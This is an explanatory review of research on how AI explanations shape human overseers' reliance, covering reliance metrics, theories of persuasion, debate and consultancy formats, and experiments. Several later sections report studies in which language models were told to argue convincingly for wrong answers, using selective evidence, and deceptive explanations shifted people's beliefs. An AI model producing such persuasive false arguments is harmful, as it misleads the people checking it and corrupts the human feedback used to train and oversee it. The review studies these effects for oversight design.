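# Designing AI explanations so that human overseers form their own judgements

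## What overseers need from explanations and how reliance is measured

People who check an AI system's answers often also see the AI's explanation of why each answer is right. Suppose a rater has to mark a chatbot's sentence, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics", as true or false. The AI's explanation is that the sentence is true because Curie shared the physics prize in 1903 for research on radioactivity, received a second Nobel in 1911, and was the first person to win twice. Those three facts are correct, but the sentence is false because the 1911 prize was in chemistry. A rater who vaguely remembers that Curie won twice may well mark it true, but might have looked it up if shown only the sentence.

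The rater is an overseer, meaning a person who must decide whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Auditors who inspect an AI system for a regulator are also overseers, as are doctors who read an AI's suggested diagnosis before settling on one. Raters' mistakes carry an extra danger because they can feed back into the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, developers collect people's ratings of AI outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. If raters endorse false sentences that come with good arguments, the chatbot learns to produce more of them.

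*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to keep human checks useful once AI systems outperform the people checking them. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Few people could come close to this without help. In the paper's example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract several thousand pages long. A second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a human would then have to judge only those lines.

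Overseers need AI help, but that help can replace their own judgement. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could negate the benefit of having a human in the loop. A label from such a rater adds no information beyond the AI's own opinion, yet a company collecting these labels would still record them as human approvals. Fatigue makes this worse. Raters who struggle to evaluate the content, or lack the motivation to, may assume that longer answers are better, and an answer with a full explanation is usually longer than one without.

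Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for their models that bear on people's ability to form their own judgements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, lists the "loss of human epistemic autonomy" (roughly, of people's capacity to reason their way to their own beliefs) among the harms in which Claude should avoid taking an active part. A third-party summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, lists "non-manipulative" among the document's honesty standards. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates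 Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage saying that the model may raise overlooked considerations and help a user reflect, but should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI left its red lines unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), those include a commitment not to allow the models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

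Rules of this kind have limits. The argument about Curie involves no pressure, and a model that had made the mistake itself could write it without deceit. Whether a reader catches the error then depends a good deal on what else the screen shows and when.

### The formats

Here is the Curie sentence in each of the formats that researchers have compared.

| Format | Definition | What the rater sees |
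|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | Only reasons in favour of the AI's answer | "True", with the argument about 1903 and 1911 |
| Partial explanation | An explanation with some content left out, so that the person must supply the rest | "Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and a second Nobel in 1911." The second prize's field and the verdict are missing |
| Evidence-only display | Sources or quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict | Curie's two entries in a list of Nobel laureates |
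| Delayed explanation | AI help that appears only after a wait, on request, or after the person's first answer | An empty form. Once the rater has chosen, "True" and the argument appear, and the rater may revise |
| Competing explanations | Reasons for two or more answers, or for and against one, shown together | For "true": two Nobels, both for work on radioactive substances. For "false": the second was the chemistry prize |
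| Debate | Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them | One AI defends "true", the other attacks it, and each replies to the other before the rater rules |
| Consultancy | One AI argues for one answer, right or wrong | A single AI, with instructions to defend "true", takes the rater's questions |

Consultancy is included mainly as a comparison for debate, to show how well a judge does with one persuasive adviser and no opponent. Two more terms apply across the table's categories. Cognitive forcing is any interface feature that makes people think about the problem before they can accept the AI's answer. The simplest example is asking them for their own answer first. Evaluative AI is decision support that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one, which makes it a kind of competing explanation.

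Some comparisons between formats change two things at once. For example, an evidence-only display removes both the AI's reasoning and its verdict. If raters do better with it than with a one-sided explanation, either removal could be the cause. To tell which, an experiment needs another condition, such as showing the verdict alone.

### Measuring reliance

Overseers over-rely on an AI when they accept a wrong answer from it and would have done better without that answer. They under-rely on it when they reject or ignore a correct answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, which requires being able to tell them apart.

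If an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, an overseer who accepts every answer scores 80. An overseer who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones scores 72 plus 12, or 84, because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer yields the right one. That is four more than the AI scores alone. If the overseer would have scored below 84 alone, the pair shows complementarity, which means the human and AI together do better than either does alone.

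The score of 84 does not reveal how the overseer got there. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe a finer measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each person first answers without help, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The measure uses only the items on which the advice could have made a difference, and it has two parts:

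- Relative AI reliance takes the items where the person began wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the items where the person began right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share on which the person held out.

Suppose the overseer who scored 84 would have scored 74 alone, with first answers that fell out like this:

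| First answer | AI's answer | Items | What the overseer does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Holds out on 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps the shared mistake | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 12 out of 14, about 86%. This person is rather stubborn, which makes them hard to mislead but also hard to correct. A colleague with the same first answers might switch on all 20 items in the second row but keep their first answer on only 4 of the 14 in the third. The colleague would also finish on 84, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 29%. An interface designer would want to do opposite things for these two people, but couldn't tell them apart by their accuracy.

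The last row of the table shows why it is worth collecting the overseer's answer before showing the AI's advice. The stubborn overseer accepts eight wrong AI answers, but had already made the same mistake on six of them, so the advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one only twice. Researchers who show the advice from the start cannot separate the mistakes the overseer would have made anyway from those the advice caused, and will usually report all eight as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call this older way of counting the traditional view. They found it in ten of their 22 studies and the measure of Schemmer and colleagues in another ten. The other two used a third scheme, based on whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental.

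However, asking participants to answer before they see the AI's answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that used a two-step or multi-step procedure. People who see the AI's answer at once, as many do at work, may rely on it more than the participants in those studies did.

### Why accuracy and trust ratings mislead

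If the AI improves until it is right on 95 of 100 items, the original overseer, who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, scores 85.5 plus 3, or 88.5. Accepting everything would score 95. The overseer is as discerning as before, but now has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. Even catching all five errors would raise the score only to 90.5.

The general condition is short. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. The overseer's score is *ap* + *r*(1 − *p*), and it beats plain acceptance only when

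*r*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*)*p*,

that is, when the errors caught outnumber the right answers thrown away. With *a* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the break-even point is an AI that is right six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. Above that level, an experiment that scores formats by final accuracy will favour whichever one makes people accept everything. With the AI at 95%, a format that switched off all human judgement would come out 6.5 points ahead of one that let people find three errors in five.

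Which of the two is better depends on how much harm the errors do. For trivia, it is sensible to simply accept the answers. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous fault might willingly reject nine or ten sound answers to find three bad ones, particularly if a rejection only triggers a second look. Accuracy doesn't reflect that preference because it weights every mistake equally. It was still the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Of the 22 studies, 16 used it, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

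Asking people how much they trust the AI is easier than measuring how much they rely on it, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the photographs, it listed the ingredients it had recognised, called a deductive explanation. For the other half, it gave an inductive explanation by showing four pictures of meals that it classed as similar.

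The 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, rating it 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44 with the pictures. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either, at 81% and 78%. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the pictures. Trust ratings therefore favoured the explanation that left people worse at catching errors, and overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since it did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Participants who saw explanations averaged 74% correct, compared with 68% for a group that saw only recommendations, but accepting every recommendation would have scored about 75%. The participants were online crowd workers with nothing at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to professionals. Buçinca and colleagues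 repeated the experiment with a nearly identical set-up, and the main results held.

People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that one person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, while another may have to use a system they distrust. Eight of the 22 studies counted how often people agreed with the AI, which records behaviour but does not distinguish accepting a right answer from accepting a wrong one.

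A person can also rely on an AI appropriately, item by item, and be no better at the task once the AI is gone. Independent understanding is a grasp of the task, or of the AI, that lets a person judge new cases without being told the answer. The direct way to measure it is to test people without the AI's help. Some researchers have used a shortcut and asked people to predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues also tried this, with 183 other participants and the same photographs. Participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and this time they gave higher trust ratings to the AI that showed similar meals. A designer who saw only these results would not have learned that the ingredient list made wrong recommendations harder to resist.

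## Theories of why explanations persuade and what might build understanding instead

Researchers have offered several accounts of why an explanation such as that list of ingredients can persuade people without helping them judge. Different accounts focus on how much an explanation reveals about whether the answer is right, how people think, how much effort checking takes, and whether the AI should recommend an answer at all. They overlap, but they would lead a designer to build different interfaces.

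### What a convincing explanation is worth

On the informational account, explanations help only if they convince people more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its explanations convince people of 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People are then convinced of 80 answers, 56 right and 24 wrong. Since 70% of those are right, a convinced reader should be as sure as before reading. If the explanations convince people of only 40% of the wrong answers, people are convinced of 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and a convinced reader should be about 82% sure.

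This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is again the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of right answers that convince and *w* the share of wrong answers that convince, then

P(right, given convinced) = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

For a given AI, how sure a convinced reader should be that an answer is right depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*. A more eloquent AI might convince people of 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Its readers would be convinced more often, but a convinced reader should be only about 73% sure. Readers can feel how convincing an explanation is, but they usually cannot know *w*.

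An explanation's failure to convince can also be evidence that the answer is wrong. If readers are convinced by 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they are left unconvinced by 14 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They do best to reject these, which gives them a score of 74, against 70 for accepting everything. When both rates are 80%, the same policy scores only 62.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this account in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions on a stated task, and compare that with the best any reader could do with the same information. Their ideal reader knows how every possible input bears on the right answer. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can therefore help only because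 real readers may miss something in the input that it makes easier to find.

The account does not cover everything that explanations do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but highlighting random words, which gives no information about whether a review is fake, raised it by about seven. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the possibility that in studies like this, where the AI is much better at the task than the participants, explanations may simply lead people to trust the AI blindly.

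### Rules of thumb about the AI

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) explain blind trust with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Slow thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly. They form a general rule, such as "this AI knows about food", and apply it from case to case, rarely examining each recommendation and its explanation. They then take an explanation as a sign of competence, even when they have not followed its content.

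If that is right, better explanations will do little good until something makes people read them. Cognitive forcing is meant to do this. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative make doctors question their first impressions. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI but did not eliminate it.

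Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, extend the theory by treating AI as a "System 3". They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when people had no chatbot, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

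These results show that people followed the chatbot, but not why. Someone who sensibly concluded that chatbots are usually right would have lost accuracy on the same problems as someone who stopped thinking.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, warns against dismissing intuition. In one study of diagnosis in gastroenterology, intuition significantly outperformed step-by-step reasoning. Many well-known biases also shrink when people can practise a task and get feedback. The experiments in which people ignored explanations mostly used lay participants with little at stake. Effort alone also isn't enough when people lack the relevant information. A rater who thinks hard about the Curie sentence, but doesn't know the field of the 1911 prize and cannot look it up, will still be guessing.

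### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) agree that people avoid effort, but they see over-reliance as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being right. The check is then worth a fifth of a cent when a right answer pays one cent, and ten cents when it pays fifty.

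This would explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. In the food studies, for example, going through the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as judging the meal from the photograph, so the explanation didn't make checking any easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

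The first study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no difference on easy mazes, which people could solve just as quickly themselves, but on hard mazes it reduced over-reliance. It did not help on medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to.

The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. When people had to trace written directions ("left, up, right") through the maze, they over-relied on the AI more than when they saw the highlighted path, and no less than when they had no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version, and each received three wrong suggestions.

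In one of the last two studies, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty cents reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes. In the other, people chose between the suggestion alone for 100 credits and the suggestion with an explanation for less. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for written directions.

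In a related claim, Fok and Weld argue that explanations in general help to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A path through a maze is slow to find but quick to check, and so is the answer to a factual question when the AI quotes a trusted source. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow such a quick check, because an AI can highlight praise for the special effects and conclude that the review is positive even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

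Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from published studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so hindsight may have made it look stronger.

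They also think that for most tasks, no explanation can make the AI's advice easy to check. For example, nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. In such cases they prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy, so accepting advice from an AI expected to do better than the person counts as appropriate even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that only verifiable explanations are useful. A note that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't verify anything about the case at hand, but it can lead people to use their own knowledge. That seems right, and it is compatible with a weaker version of the claim, that easy checking is one of several good ways to improve decisions.

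The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong explanation contained a visible error that people could spot without outside knowledge. The Curie argument contains no such error, since each of its facts is true. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques whose explanations take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

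Raising the stakes does not reliably lead people to judge AI advice well. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, a rate people can lower by distrusting every suggestion. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives reduced reliance both where people outperform the AI and where it outperforms them, which in the second case is under-reliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy led them to request AI advice less often and answer better, but having advice available still nearly stopped them from withholding judgement. Shaw and Nave found that bonuses and feedback improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

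The cost-benefit account also implies that people should check AI less as it improves, which is awkward for oversight. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect check on a fifty-cent question is worth only half a cent on average. Checking less may be reasonable for the rater, who loses a few cents at most by approving a false sentence, but the harm falls on whoever later believes the chatbot.

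### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller objects to the recommendation itself. In Miller's example, one friend, Bluster, always tells you what to do and then defends the advice, while another, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most AI decision aids work like Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "recommend and defend". People shown a recommendation may fixate on it, and those who disagree get little help assessing the alternatives. Miller considers cognitive forcing an improvement, but describes it as Bluster pausing before giving an opinion.

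Evaluative AI is Miller's proposal for building Prudence. It draws on research into how people explain surprising events. They think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the best fit until something new turns up. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to pick a few likely options, then test them one at a time. Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions follows the same steps. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. In one example, the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

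Some of Miller's evidence supports a slightly different design. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This favours asking people for an answer and then challenging it, rather than laying out all the options evenly from the start.

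Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort. The approach is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by people with time to explore. That does not describe a rater with hundreds of chatbot answers to get through, and Miller allows that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale.

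Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a way to compute such assessments. They represent evidence and hypotheses as points in a network, joined by links that mark support or attack. Each point and link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. A formula then works upwards from the evidence, raising a hypothesis's weight for its supporters and lowering it for its attackers. In a simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. With every point starting at 0.5 and every link at 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31.

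Doctors who distrust a test result could lower its weight and see whether the ranking of hypotheses changes. Yin and colleagues call this contestability. They list other principles that a ranking should satisfy, including that two hypotheses with the same evidence must rank equally (equivalence) and that changes that leave the evidence for and against in balance must not alter the ranking. They do not know whether existing formulas keep the ranking stable when the weights change slightly.

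The proposal is a position paper without a user study, and it assumes that the arguments and weights are already correct. That is a large assumption if a language model supplies them. Under the dominance principle, a hypothesis with additional supporting evidence must rank no lower than an otherwise equal rival, so a model that can produce plausible support for anything could raise the rank of whichever hypothesis it argued for most. The ranking also brings back something close to a recommendation. Yin and colleagues say it reflects the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but in 2023 Miller warned that even showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option.

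### Do two arguments inform more than one?

The Bayes example also applies to a reader who sees an argument for each side of a yes-or-no question. Suppose the argument for the true answer convinces the reader 80% of the time and the argument for the false answer 40% of the time, independently. Over 100 questions, only the true side convinces on 48 and only the false side on eight. On the other 44, both convince or neither does. A reader with no knowledge of the topic and no verdict from the AI must guess on those 44, and will get about 70 of the 100 questions right.

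Here are the best scores such a reader could reach with different displays, if the AI's own verdict is right 70% of the time:

| What the reader sees | False side convinces 40% of the time | False side convinces 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 70 | 70 |
| Verdict and the argument for it | 74 | 70 |
| Two arguments, no verdict | 70 | 50 |
| Two arguments and the verdict | 79 | 70 |

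A second argument therefore adds information when the truth is easier to argue for. When the arguments for both sides are equally fluent whatever the truth, the second adds nothing, and a reader who cannot see the verdict can only guess. Real readers, however, usually know something about the topic and may give a verdict more weight than it deserves. Withholding the verdict can help only for reasons like these.

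Two arguments can also help by showing the rater what to check. In the Curie example, both sides agree that there were two prizes but disagree about the field of the second, so the rater knows what to look up. The theory of debate relies partly on this. Fok and Weld discuss a similar case, where the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route. They conjecture that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. This would work only if the AI drew the routes honestly, because people can judge a drawn route's length at a glance but can't easily see that a shorter one exists.

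### What the accounts predict for each format

Applied to the formats, the four accounts lead to different expectations:

| Format | Informational | Dual-process | Cost-benefit | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | Helps if wrong answers get weaker arguments | People accept more answers, right or wrong | Helps if checking it is much easier than the task | People fixate on one option |
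| Partial explanation | Helps if the missing part made wrong answers convincing | Helps if the gap makes people think | Helps if the gap is cheap to fill | Little help with other options |
| Evidence-only display | Helps if the evidence bears directly on the answer | Helps, as there is no verdict to accept | Helps if the sources are quick to read | Helps if it includes evidence against |
| Delayed explanation | The explanation is no more informative than before | Helps by interrupting the rule of thumb | Helps if waiting makes blind acceptance less attractive | Little help, as the AI still defends one answer |
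| Competing explanations | Help if the true side argues better | Help if the conflict makes people think | Help if they show what to check, but take longer to read | Help, especially if people choose what to explore |
| Debate | Helps if rebuttals hurt false answers more | People may follow the more fluent side | Helps if it narrows to one checkable point | Both sides appear, but the debaters choose the points |

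Delayed explanations distinguish between the accounts most clearly, because they can have exactly the same wording as explanations shown immediately. If people catch more of the AI's errors after a delay, the wording cannot be the reason. Buçinca and colleagues would attribute the improvement to more deliberate thinking, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing, such as this delay, makes simply relying on the AI take more effort.

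## Experiments with complete, one-sided explanations

Chatbots usually argue for the answers they give, so most people see a one-sided explanation by default. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see it alongside the answer with people who see only the answer. Comparing them with people who get no help would not be enough, because people might do better just by copying the AI's answer.

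### What the argument adds to the bare answer

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting its every answer.

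Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Another group also saw reasons for the answer, either highlighted words in the reviews or a one- or two-sentence argument for the LSAT answer.

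On beer reviews, people working with the AI got 89% right without explanations and 88% with them. Both groups did better than the AI alone and than people working alone, who got 82%. The explanations contributed nothing to this complementarity, and they made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

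Highlighted words are a crude kind of explanation, and language models can now write fluent prose about each case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prose does any better. Half of their 320 online participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain income. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the answer in each case and was right about 70% of the time.

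A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw GPT-4o's explanation of it, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants could not answer until it was complete. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was just short of significant, and extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off.

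People relied more on a fairly accurate AI without becoming more accurate, but this doesn't prove that they became worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers. They gain 3.5 points and lose 1.5, so their accuracy rises by only two points. An experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss a difference that small.

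Marusich and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in analyses they had not planned in advance. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This gap was narrower with explanations, because people followed more of the wrong predictions. With the prediction alone, 30% of participants outscored the AI, compared with 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with mildly persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, though the difference was not significant. People also took longer to answer after reading extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

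These results suggest poorer discrimination but don't establish it. GPT-4o was also already an old model when the study came out. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations for the same cases with newer models and thought the texts were similar enough that people would probably react similarly, but they did not test this on people.

One reason the explanations did not help may be that participants already had the same table of facts as the AI.

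In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the explanation for each participant. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced a specialised vision model.

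| Stage | Correct | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy. Only the explanation raised their confidence, and it did not make them more accurate. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

In a second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone got 25% right, and those with AI help got between 54% and 61%, with no significant difference between kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, students who read Claude's explanations rejected its answer and found the right one only 16% of the time. Students who instead saw the AI's probability for each option did so 38% of the time. Differences in this recovery rate narrowly missed statistical significance,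 and the probabilities came from a different model.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for features of a chatbot's response that help people notice when it is wrong. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it in nine of those cases. Over the whole study, people ended up rejecting a wrong answer 11 times, seven of them after checking a source. Others became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

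The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model, "Theta", which was right on half of them. Theta's responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

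| What people saw with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw the answer alone.

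If half of an AI's answers are right and people accept them at the rates in the table, then by Bayes' rule an accepted answer has a 49% chance of being right with explanations and a 52% chance with sources. A developer who collected these approvals would learn almost nothing about which answers were correct. Approvals would probably be more informative on ordinary questions, where the truth is less surprising.

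The sources helped, although Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. On questions that Theta got wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but did not click. Since people chose whether to click, the difference may partly reflect that more careful people clicked. The links were also unusually good, as all led to real, relevant pages and most of the information on those pages was accurate. Participants always saw Theta's answer as well, so the display did not show evidence alone.

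Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves in a way that showed the answer was wrong. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions could have made people more doubtful.

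### Arguments for wrong answers

If readers catch errors partly by noticing flaws in the explanation, it matters how well an AI can argue for something false. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 common-sense questions and chose a wrong answer to each that was almost as good as the right one. They told language models to convince an audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument.

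GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Ratings rose much less for Anthropic's Claude, from 3.66 to 3.72, and for GPT-3.5, from 3.74 to 3.84. These figures don't show which model argued best. The average ratings before the explanations should have been about the same, since raters had not yet read anything by the models, but they differed by as much as 0.78, more than any of the increases. Some of the wrong answers are also debatable. For instance, the answer key lists "trouble" as a wrong answer for something the government sometimes has too much of.

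Raters gave GPT-4's arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so they evidently found few false statements. But when Ajwani and colleagues used another version of GPT-4 to look for persuasive techniques, it found selective use of evidence in 79% of these arguments. The argument about Curie's prizes also uses evidence selectively.

Ajwani and colleagues did not test explanations of right answers, so their results cannot show whether people find true arguments more convincing than false ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Half the labels were wrong. Some participants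 saw only the label, and others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early language model.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases the label caused most of the shift in belief, and adding the explanation made the shift a little over 40% larger.

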